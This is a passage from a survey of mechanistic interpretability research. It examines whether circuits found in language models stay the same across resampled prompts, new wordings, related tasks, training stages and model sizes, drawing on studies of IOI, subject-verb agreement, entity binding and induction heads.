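MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, has researchers run their methods on the same tasks and models with the same formulas, which removes the differences in procedure that Miller's team found between earlier studies. It can therefore show which method finds more faithful circuits under its chosen ablation. In a pretrained model whose full mechanism is unknown, though, it can't show that the highest-scoring circuit is the right one, and any bias from the ablation affects the scores. MIB's tests for causal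 variables are stricter, because an intervention has to change the model's answer as a stated algorithm predicts. But intervening on a direction can meet that requirement by activating a dormant pathway, so a high score on these tests still needs supporting evidence about what the model does without intervention.

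## Same task, different prompts: does the circuit stay the same?

Suppose two groups of researchers look for the circuit behind subject-verb agreement in the same model, and their circuits share only a third of their edges. The groups may have drawn different nouns at random from the same list or used different sentence structures, or the model may have two ways of choosing the verb. Only the last explanation would be a discovery about the model, and researchers can't distinguish it from the others by comparing edges.

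### New samples of the same prompts

Most search methods average each edge's score over many prompts, so the result depends on how much the scores vary. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured this variation exactly for IOI in GPT-2 small by patching every edge separately on every prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. For EAP's gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

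Averaging removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is enough to identify a dominant edge, but not to rank edges with nearly equal scores. If a researcher keeps the top 500 edges, and the scores of those ranked 450 to 550 differ by a few per cent, a new sample of prompts will move many of them in or out of the circuit even though no score has changed much.

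Méloux and colleagues then repeated the whole search on altered datasets for IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement, in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with a billion parameters. Some datasets were bootstrap samples, drawn from the original prompts with some repeated and others left out. Others contained newly generated or paraphrased prompts. In the table, circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

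| Change to the dataset | Average edge overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Oddly, bootstrap samples gave the lowest overlap, even though they share many prompts. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges vary with the sample while the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts. However, the rows don't cover the same experiments, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts.

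Many of the circuits also matched the model poorly. On IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuits disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of prompts under every setting tried. Differences between such circuits are better evidence about the search than about the model. The greater-than results are more informative. Two versions of EAP-IG found circuits with almost the same error (0.20 and 0.19), but one had 10 edges and the other 28, and their overlap was only 0.086.

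Some of the instability comes from the scoring formula. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a variant of EAP-IG called CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching). It uses the same gradients, taken in steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, but combines them differently:

EAP-IG score = total change in the activation × average gradient
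CEAP score = sum over the steps of (change in that step × gradient in that step)

Wu and colleagues construct a case where the difference matters. Over three steps, the first edge's activation changes by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, while the gradients are 1, 0 and 1. Multiplying each change by its gradient and adding the results gives the edge's real effect on the output, 2/3. EAP-IG instead multiplies the total change of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 10/9. A second edge changes by 1 in each step with a constant gradient of 1/3, so its real effect is 1, and both methods score it correctly. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first edge higher, although its real effect is smaller.

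CEAP provably ranks edges correctly whenever the output is a sum of separate branches, which real networks only approximate. In a test on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, CEAP and EAP-IG each found circuits from four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from a set of about 10,000. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, but were not consistently more faithful. Some of the variation that researchers might attribute to the model is therefore avoidable noise from the method.

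Circuits can also be quite stable under resampling. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for the circuit that makes a model expect a person after "The victim was examined by the" but a thing after "The victim was blinded by the". In each of four models, they ran EAP-IG on three sets of prompts. The circuits reached the same faithfulness at the same size, with overlaps between 0.8 and 1.0. The design may have helped, because all the prompts had the same structure, the researchers kept only those on which the model showed a clear preference, and they averaged the logits of several hundred nouns. But these stable circuits transferred unevenly to related animacy tasks, so stability under resampling doesn't imply that a circuit will work on other kinds of prompt.

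A single circuit's score can also vary greatly between prompts. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness, the distance between the faithfulness score and 1. On one agreement prompt it reached about 20, even though they had found the circuit using that prompt alone. They attribute such extremes mainly to dividing by the full model's effect. If the corrupted prompt changes the model's preference by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.05, unfaithfulness is |1 − 5| = 4, although the two changes differ by only 0.04. If the changes are 0.40 and 0.30, they differ by 0.10, but unfaithfulness is only 0.25.

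The edges left out of a circuit also matter more when the model's preference is weak. Wu and colleagues found that the most important edges then contribute much less than usual, while the many minor edges contribute about the same. The omitted edges therefore account for a larger share of the total. This makes an extreme score on one prompt poor evidence that the model uses a different mechanism for that prompt.

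### New wording

Changing the sentence structure can change the circuit much more than resampling does. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts, which were written in many different templates. The templates fell into two groups that shared almost no circuit edges with each other, although circuits within each group overlapped substantially. Noise between single prompts can't explain the low overlap between groups, because it would have lowered the overlap within them too.

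One possible reason is the position of the noun that determines the verb. In "The teachers the parent", that noun is the last word, so the model can use its grammatical number at the position where it predicts the verb. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the noun is near the start, so the model needs an extra step to carry its number forward, even though people regard both cases as agreement.

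Wu and colleagues tested each of these two prompts with the other's circuit. The table gives the probability of verbs that fit the prompt minus the probability of verbs that don't.

| What they ran | "The senators like…" | "The teachers the parent" |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| The prompt's own circuit | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| The other prompt's circuit | 0.26 | −0.22 |

The senators circuit made the model prefer the wrong verbs on the teachers prompt, but the teachers circuit preserved most of the model's preference for the correct verbs on the senators prompt. Wu and colleagues present the failure as a warning to anyone hoping to control a model's behaviour with a circuit found on other prompts. The two circuits have an overlap of only 0.126, which is the same for the transfer that failed and the one that worked.

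They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since a task can be worded in unlimited ways. The number of wordings alone doesn't show this. Their agreement templates produced only two clearly separated groups, so the number of circuits may grow much more slowly than the number of templates. But nobody yet has a principled way to predict which templates share a circuit, so researchers have to test each new kind of sentence.

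Another experiment tested whether training a model with most of its weights at zero would force it to use one circuit for all templates. In models trained on code, the circuits for different templates overlapped more as the number of non-zero weights fell. The circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, so each component may simply have been used for more purposes.

Patching and averaging can both introduce differences between circuits. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) avoids both with ACC++, a method that traces a circuit for one prompt from a single run, without a corrupted prompt. ACC++ starts with a head that affects the answer and looks for the signals that make it attend to a particular token. A head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying their vectors with a matrix. ACC++ splits this matrix into separate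 directions and treats what one earlier component writes along one direction as a candidate signal. It removes the strongest candidates until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold, then repeats this for the heads that wrote those signals.

On IOI, the resulting circuits formed clear clusters. In GPT-2 small, the clusters depended on whether the giver or the receiver came first in the sentence, while in Pythia-160M they depended on smaller changes in wording. Heads in different clusters received systematically different signals, which Franco and colleagues interpret as distinct mechanisms for identifying the right name.

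GPT-2 may instead use the same mechanism for both orders of the names. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the relative position of the repeated name, and reversing the names should change that signal even if the mechanism stays the same. Patching in the reversed position made the model prefer the other name, so the later heads can evidently use signals from either order. This suggests that both orders share at least the last part of the mechanism.

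Franco and colleagues also traced IOI prompts in four languages. The circuits used many of the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language, and circuits for related languages were more alike. Comparing components alone would not have revealed this difference. ACC++ explains why heads attend where they do, so it may miss differences that arise elsewhere, such as inside MLP blocks.

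### Transfer between variants of a task

Rai and colleagues ran the largest set of transfer tests. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, entity binding, addition and completing a repeated sequence of words. The variants differed in complexity, syntax or the kind of words used. IOI prompts, for example, could have three people instead of two, a passive verb, or labels such as "Person X" instead of names. Entity binding prompts list objects and boxes, as in "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C", and ask what one box contains.

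For each variant, they used EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges. They then measured how much faithfulness is lost when a circuit from variant i replaces variant j's own circuit:

loss from i to j = faithfulness of j's circuit on j − faithfulness of i's circuit on j

They counted a transfer as failed if this loss was larger than the random variation they estimated by resampling the test prompts. They made 136 comparisons between pairs of variants in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

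| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

A circuit can work well on only some of the prompts for a task, as the entity binding task shows. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on prompts that ask about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts but only 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth box. The lists and the form of the question were the same, so testing only first-box prompts would not have revealed the drop.

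The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret. One variant may require all the steps of the other plus some extra ones, or the two may use different mechanisms that share some parts. Noise in the search could also explain some of the failures. Rai and colleagues estimated the variation due to the test prompts, but their estimate doesn't include the variation from finding the circuit again on a new sample. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are therefore the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for variants of one task.

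Successful transfer in both directions doesn't prove that there is only one mechanism either. In another experiment, Rai and colleagues ran the search on a dataset that was half addition and half entity binding. The table gives the faithfulness of three circuits in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
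| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well as the specialised ones on both tasks. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit and 2% in neither. It was mostly two circuits combined, which could not be seen from its faithfulness scores. The same could happen when researchers mix several templates to make a circuit more general.

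To separate such mixtures, Rai and colleagues group prompts on which the same edges have high scores, then find a circuit for each group. The grouping completely separated prompts from different tasks. For the seven pairs of variants that failed in both directions, most prompts also fell into groups dominated by one variant. In four of the seven, the circuits for the groups clearly worked on different variants, although random groups also showed a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, the method did not consistently reveal more structure than random groups did. The method can suggest where mechanisms differ, but researchers still have to test whether they do.

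### Different edges that do the same work

Bayat Makou and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which circuits looked different but worked on each other's prompts. Each prompt contained a series of unrelated words (A B C D E T), ten other words, and then A B C D E again, which the model had to continue with T. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how common the words were in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three samples per condition in each of five Pythia models, giving 75 circuits.

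Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. To see whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with a core of edges that appeared in all five conditions, then added the edges found in only one band. If those edges did something specific to rare words, for example, adding them should improve accuracy on rare words much more than on other words.

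| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gain on the same band (points) | Accuracy gain on other bands (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The supposedly specialised edges helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. Only about 1% of them appeared in all three samples, compared with 57% to 82% of core edges. EAP-IG ranked most of them too low to be included in a circuit of the same size, while core edges were well above the cut-off. ACDC seems to have been choosing between edges of similar value, so small differences in the prompts affected which ones it kept.

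The core of edges that appeared in all five conditions wasn't enough to do the task. In the largest model, it recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. But the edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters, even though they included none of the edges specific to one band. Different sets of edges could complete the core, so the model probably has several routes for the same information and doesn't need all of them.

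This result depends on scoring circuits at the edge level. If a head has 50 outgoing connections and the search selects two, edge-level scoring keeps only those two, while source-level scoring keeps all 50. Switching to source-level scoring raised the accuracy of the core shared by all five conditions by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest. Source-level scoring can therefore make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect, and it can make two different sets of edges look equivalent because they start from the same components.

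A pipeline that never detects different mechanisms would also produce this result, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a positive control, a case where they knew the mechanisms differed. They trained small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cue tokens. One cue meant that the model should copy a word from the prompt, and the other meant that it should ignore the rest of the prompt and give a memorised answer. Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those seven, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged only the copying, and removing the MLP blocks from the same layers damaged only the memorised answers.

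In all six, the pipeline detected the difference. The average overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help on the other, where their average effect was about −6% of that on their own rule. The control shows that the tests can detect two completely separate routes. It is weaker evidence that they can detect a partial difference inside a large language model, where two mechanisms might share most of their components.

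Some results don't fit the idea that the circuits are interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found using words from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits found using more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. The model's answer also stabilises in later layers when the words are rare, so the processing differs, though not necessarily the algorithm.

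They also swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands. In models with 160 million or more parameters, the model gave the answer from the prompt that supplied the activation in at least 94% of cases. The swap worked best in late layers, where the activation may already contain the answer. So the result shows that the model represents answers in a compatible form across bands, but not that it finds them in the same way.

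A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results, with edges specific to one band helping the other bands 94% to 99% as much as their own. Wu and colleagues found near-zero overlap for the same task, but they changed the sentence pattern, while Bayat Makou and colleagues kept one pattern and changed only the nouns. Swapping a common noun for a rare one doesn't change which word the verb must agree with or where that word is.

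### What overlap and transfer can show

The table sets some of these edge overlaps beside the corresponding transfer results.

| Comparison | Edge overlap | Result of transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Common and rare words, Pythia-1.4B | 0.366 | 92.1% and 71.7% accuracy in the two directions |
| First and eighth box, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.41 | First-box circuit drops to a faithfulness of 0.27 |
| Two trained rules, small transformers | 0.211 | Fails |
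| Senators and teachers, GPT-2 small | 0.126 | Works one way, reverses the preference the other way |

The circuits for the first and eighth boxes overlap more than those for common and rare words, yet they transfer much worse. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different models and search methods. But even within a single study, overlap barely helps predict transfer. Rai and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that transferred neither way.

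Low overlap between circuits doesn't show whether there is one mechanism or two. Real differences lower the overlap, but it can also be low because the search picked different edges from several that would do equally well. Repeating the search on the same kind of prompt provides a baseline. In Pythia-1.4B, the overlap between bands of prompts is 0.366, only slightly below the 0.385 that repeated searches within a band reach.

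Circuit size also affects what counts as a high overlap. Two random circuits that each contain a fraction p of the edges have an expected overlap of about p / (2 − p), which is 0.03 for circuits with 5% of the edges and 0.33 for circuits with half of them. An overlap of 0.3 is therefore well above chance for the smaller circuits and slightly below it for the larger ones.

A transfer test adds information about function by checking whether a circuit found on one set of prompts works on another. If it does, its edges are sufficient for the second set, even if a new search there would have selected different ones. Transfer from the first set to the second can also differ from transfer in the other direction, while overlap is the same in both. The evidence is strongest when the circuits are small and the researcher scores them at the edge level. A circuit that includes half the model may transfer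 well simply because it leaves so little out.

Transfer tests measure whether a circuit is sufficient under a particular ablation, and the ablation can supply part of the answer, as it did for the IOI circuit on prompts that repeat both names. The tests also don't identify the algorithm. The mixed circuit for addition and entity binding works on both tasks because it contains two mechanisms, and the multilingual IOI results suggest that the same components can work with different signals. A model could also run one algorithm with different heads for different sentence structures, and then the circuits would fail to transfer. To extend a claim about an algorithm to new prompts, researchers need to swap intermediate results between the original prompts and the new ones.

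### Stable circuits and the model's own generalisation

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, asks whether changes in a circuit can show where a model will generalise badly. A model that has learned one method of addition should use it for numbers of any length. If a model needs a new method for each length, it will eventually be given numbers of a length it has no method for.

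Sun scores every edge by the average change in performance after ablating it, and calls the full set of scores a soft circuit. This avoids having to choose a cut-off and select a subset of edges. Sun measures the similarity between two soft circuits by the rank correlation of their scores. A model is stable on a task if the soft circuits for its subtasks have a high average correlation, however the task is divided.

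Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks, one for each combination of one to eight digits in the first and second numbers, and compared their soft circuits in Google's Gemma-2-2B. Linking subtasks whose circuits had a correlation of at least 0.6 gave roughly five families, including sums with equal numbers of digits, sums where the first number is longer and sums where the second is longer. The number depends heavily on this threshold. At 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed a single family, so they share some important edges.

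The families corresponded to differences in performance. Addition gives the same result in either order, but Gemma was generally more accurate when the longer number came first. For some pairs of lengths, reversing the order changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Accuracy declined smoothly within a family. It dropped sharply between some neighbouring subtasks from different families, such as six digits plus six and six digits plus seven.

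Sun treats this as a correlation that may indicate a causal link. The difficulty of a subtask could also affect both measurements, since the edge scores depend on the model's performance before and after ablation. A change of circuit also does not necessarily mean that a model will fail. A model could have one accurate circuit for sums that start with the longer number and another for sums that start with the shorter one. It would count as unstable but still add correctly.

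## Do circuits carry over to other tasks and other models?

If a language model had a separate circuit for everything it can do, a full list of its circuits would be about as hard to understand as the model itself. Researchers therefore want to know whether circuits for different tasks share parts, and whether a circuit found in one model helps explain other models.

Two circuits can resemble each other in three ways. They share components if the same heads or MLP blocks appear in both, and they share wiring if the same connections carry information between those components. They share an algorithm if both perform the same steps, even with different components. None of these guarantees the others. For example, the IOI circuits for different languages used many of the same components but passed different signals between them.

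### Names and colours

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with a task about coloured objects. A typical prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks what colour the pencil is. They used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads, because GPT-2 Small does badly on the coloured-objects task. They first repeated the IOI analysis on the larger model and found the same kinds of head.

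Path patching on the coloured-objects prompts then produced a similar circuit. Some heads detect that "pencil" in the question occurred earlier in the prompt. Others, which Merullo and colleagues call content gatherers, carry information about the pencil to the final position. Mover heads, which include the name movers from IOI, attend to the three colours and raise the logit of whichever they attend to most. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to the rate expected from guessing among the three colours. Doing the same to random heads in those layers made no difference.

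The two circuits shared 25 of their 32 distinct heads (78%), when each circuit was taken to be the most important 2% of heads for its task. Three S-inhibition heads and one negative mover head were only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherer heads were only in the other.

This figure isn't typical of pairs of tasks, because Merullo and colleagues chose coloured objects after noticing that it seemed to need the same strategy as IOI. They also examined two less similar tasks. The IOI circuit included three of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit, and four of the 16 in the circuit for naming a country's capital. Those four were mover heads, which in the capitals task copied the capital from the position of the country's name. Circuits that otherwise have little in common can therefore share a few heads that do a general job.

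The researchers also ran an intervention to test whether the shared heads do the same thing on both tasks, which overlap alone doesn't show. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours but was wrong half the time, which suggested it was failing to rule out the other two. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads rule out a name by reducing the name movers' attention to it. The researchers forced the three S-inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

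The higher accuracy is not very surprising, since the intervention supplied information about which answers were wrong. The mover heads' response is better evidence. On prompts the model had already answered correctly, these heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the IOI circuit. This supports the claim that a signal from the S-inhibition heads redirects the mover heads whether the options are names or colours. It doesn't show that GPT-2 Medium normally uses this connection for colours. Without the intervention, the S-inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours and made the answers slightly worse.

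The overlap may also shrink in larger models. In a preliminary comparison of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the logits, the two tasks shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Four of the top IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still behaved as mover heads on the coloured objects task, but they were not among the most important heads for it. A bigger model has more heads that can do a given job, so two tasks may share an algorithm without sharing many components.

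### Repair between circuits with few neurons in common

Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, tested whether a model can use activations from one task's circuit in another task when the two circuits barely overlap. Their nine tasks involve concepts that form a cycle, such as months, weekdays and clock positions. Each prompt asks for the item one or two steps forward or back. Seven of the tasks met their conditions in Qwen2.5-7B: the model did well enough, it represented the concepts on a circle, and a search found a circuit.

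In this study, a circuit is a set of MLP neurons in a single layer, at the last token. The researchers set the layer's other neurons to zero, left the rest of the model running, and required the circuit to preserve at least 80% of the layer's contribution to the answer. The median overlap between the circuits for two tasks was only 0.122.

Suppose a prompt asks for the day two days after Wednesday, and the researchers want to repair it with the months circuit. They run the weekday prompt with the months circuit's neurons set to zero, which reduces the right answer's lead over the best wrong one. They then fill those neurons with their activations from a prompt that asks for the month two months after April, because April is about as far through the year as Wednesday is through the week. The score is the share of the lost lead that comes back:

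restoration = (lead after patching − lead after zeroing) / (original lead − lead after zeroing)

The three controls were a different shift, such as two months before April; activations from the opposite side of the cycle, here October; and a random set of neurons of the same size.

Across 42 ordered pairs of tasks, activations with the matching shift restored 0.651 more of the lost lead than those with the wrong shift (95% confidence interval 0.474 to 0.838). Desai and Pendharkar conclude that circuits that share few neurons can repair one another if they perform the same operation.

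Their other main result suggests a more modest interpretation, because the matching activations restored only 0.252 more than the average of all three controls. If the advantage over the wrong shift was 0.651, then the advantages over the other two controls must average about 0.05, since (3 × 0.252 − 0.651) / 2 is 0.0525. Starting from the opposite side of the cycle, or using random neurons, therefore made little difference on average. The neurons may carry the shift that the prompt asks for rather than the result of moving around the circle. The tasks also need different rotations, since two steps are 60° for months and about 103° for weekdays.

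The low overlap is also less striking than it sounds. The researchers removed the months neurons on weekday prompts and then repaired the damage, leaving out examples where the removal had almost no effect. So the weekday task did rely on those neurons to some extent, even though the search had mostly chosen other neurons for the weekday circuit. The repeated searches on similar prompts showed that searches often pick different parts when several would work equally well. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Arithmetic in the Wild* found a single set of 28 neurons that served several cyclic tasks.

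Desai and Pendharkar found that only three of the seven circuits stayed above the 80% mark on new prompt templates. They could not check the result in a second model because they had too few usable comparisons from Llama-3.1-8B. They also acknowledge that their search could miss mechanisms in attention heads or other layers.

### What counts as the same circuit in another model

Head 9.9 is the same head in every task within one model, but its number doesn't show which head in another model corresponds to it. Swapping two heads in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the network's outputs, so training doesn't tie a function to a particular number. Researchers need some other way to match components between models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five kinds of correspondence.

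| Kind | What the components have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job |
| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training |
| Positional | They are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | They interact with other components in similar ways |
| Configurational | They occupy a similar region or form a similar shape in the space of weights |

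Trott thinks only the first is strictly necessary for saying that two circuits carry out the same function. The others make the claim more convincing and can help researchers predict which models will share a mechanism.

Trott tested two of them, development and position, on previous token heads. He used four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained nine times from different random seeds. He gave ten English stories to versions of the models saved at different stages of training and measured how much of each head's attention went to the previous token.

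Strong previous-token attention appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, in models of every size. Larger models developed it slightly earlier and more strongly. The average correlation between training curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. The position of the heads varied more. In the smallest model, for example, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

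Trott chose this as an easy case, and the agreement may not extend far beyond it. All the models learned from the same data, which could explain the similar timing. The test also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output. Random seeds can affect more than position, since small networks trained on group operations learned different representations depending on their starting weights.

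### Induction heads

Trott suggests that induction heads are particularly promising candidates for components that generalise across models. These heads help the IOI circuit detect a repeated name, and in ordinary text they continue a repeated pattern. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely because a previous token head in an earlier layer has stored, at the position of "sat", the information that "cat" came before it.

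*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers. The positions of "sat" and the second "cat" start with no information in common, so an earlier head has to supply some before a later head can match them. The rule doesn't depend on which words are involved, and it works even on sequences of random tokens. Unlike the heuristics for arithmetic, it is therefore an algorithm in the strict sense of a single method that treats all inputs the same way.

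Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training and found that induction heads formed in models of every size with more than one layer. They defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured the attention behaviour in eight small open models. The top head in each model scored between 0.869 and 0.978, while a random head would score about 0.011.

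These results are strong evidence that the function generalises, but weaker evidence that the wiring does, because a head can meet the definition without relying on a previous token head. Olsson and colleagues could trace the full two-step mechanism only in small models.

Induction heads may be so common because every language model has to predict text that repeats itself. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) provides some support for this, since training produced fewer induction heads when another part of the network did the copying. Ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 induction heads, but models with a built-in component for copying had only four, even though they copied random sequences better.

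### How much do induction heads explain?

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads produce most of a model's in-context learning, its ability to use information in the prompt to improve its predictions. They had causal evidence for this in small models, where removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, their evidence was mainly that induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time during training.

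Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the claim on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find the function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and inserted the average into prompts whose examples had shuffled answers. If this made the right answer more likely, the head was carrying information about the task.

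Removing function vector heads reduced accuracy on such tasks much more than removing induction heads did. Some heads scored fairly high on both measures, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test, this time sparing heads in the top 2% on the other measure. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads then reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing the remaining function vector heads still reduced it severely.

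Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as the models grew.

The choice of task probably matters too. If a prompt gives "hot, cold" and "big, small" as examples and then asks about "tall", the answer "short" appears nowhere in the prompt, so an induction head has nothing to copy. Crosbie and Shutova (*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, 2024) included tasks in which the model sorts word sequences into two or four categories, and the category labels do appear in the examples. When they blocked the characteristic attention pattern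 in 1% to 3% of the induction heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, performance declined in most settings. Yin and Steinhardt object that earlier ablations of this kind did not separate pure induction heads from those that also act as function vector heads.

Models also differ in how much they depend on these heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on a task with artificial token sequences, removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. *Reading Without a Reader* found that removing the strongest induction head significantly reduced copying in OPT-125M and two Pythia models, but had a weak or non-significant effect in the GPT-2 family. The finding that models have induction heads therefore generalises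 better than estimates of how much those heads matter.

What an individual head does can also change during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads and gradually lost that behaviour. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. Another possibility they consider is that these heads do both, and their induction score falls because their attention is split between the two.

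### The IOI circuit during training and at different sizes

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed whole circuits through training. It searched for circuits for IOI and three other simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at up to 154 stages of training. Models of different sizes usually learned a task after a similar number of training tokens, around the time the relevant kinds of head appeared.

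The heads that filled each role kept changing during training. Pythia-160M's performance stayed steady through these changes. Its head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Its main successor head, which raises the logit of the next item in a sequence (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), faded late in training as another head took over.

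To find out whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues measured each link in the IOI circuit with path patching. For the link from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, the formula was

importance of the link = effect of ablating the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers / effect of ablating all earlier heads' input to them

They did the same for the links from the duplicate token and induction heads to the S-inhibition heads, and from the name movers and copy suppression heads to the logits. Once the circuit had formed, the scores stayed fairly stable for the rest of training in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Most were above 50%, and those for the link to the logits were above 70%. They conclude that the algorithm persists even when individual components change.

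There is better evidence that the roles and the main wiring between them persist than that an algorithm does. The scores show which kinds of head matter and which other heads they influence, but not whether the heads work by ruling out the repeated name or by ruling out the giver. GPT-2's behaviour when both names are repeated already casts doubt on the proposed steps. With a score of just over 50%, other components could also account for much of the behaviour.

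The details vary between models too. The circuit in Pythia-160M had no duplicate token heads, while those in larger Pythia models did. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers hurt performance by lowering the logit of the right name. In the Pythia models, the corresponding copy suppression heads help by lowering the logit of the wrong name. Merullo and colleagues found that the negative mover in GPT-2 Medium, the most important head in that circuit, does the same.

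Larger Pythia models had circuits with more components, and the set of components in each circuit changed less during training. Tigges and colleagues caution that all their models come from one family trained on the same data, and that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

### Choosing the right letter in a 70-billion-parameter model

Some circuits can't carry over from small models because small models can't do the task. On a four-option multiple-choice test, DeepMind's Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters chose the right letter 26% of the time, about the same as guessing. The version with 70 billion parameters got 68%. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues therefore looked in the larger model for the circuit that picks the letter once the model has worked out which answer is right (*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, 2023).

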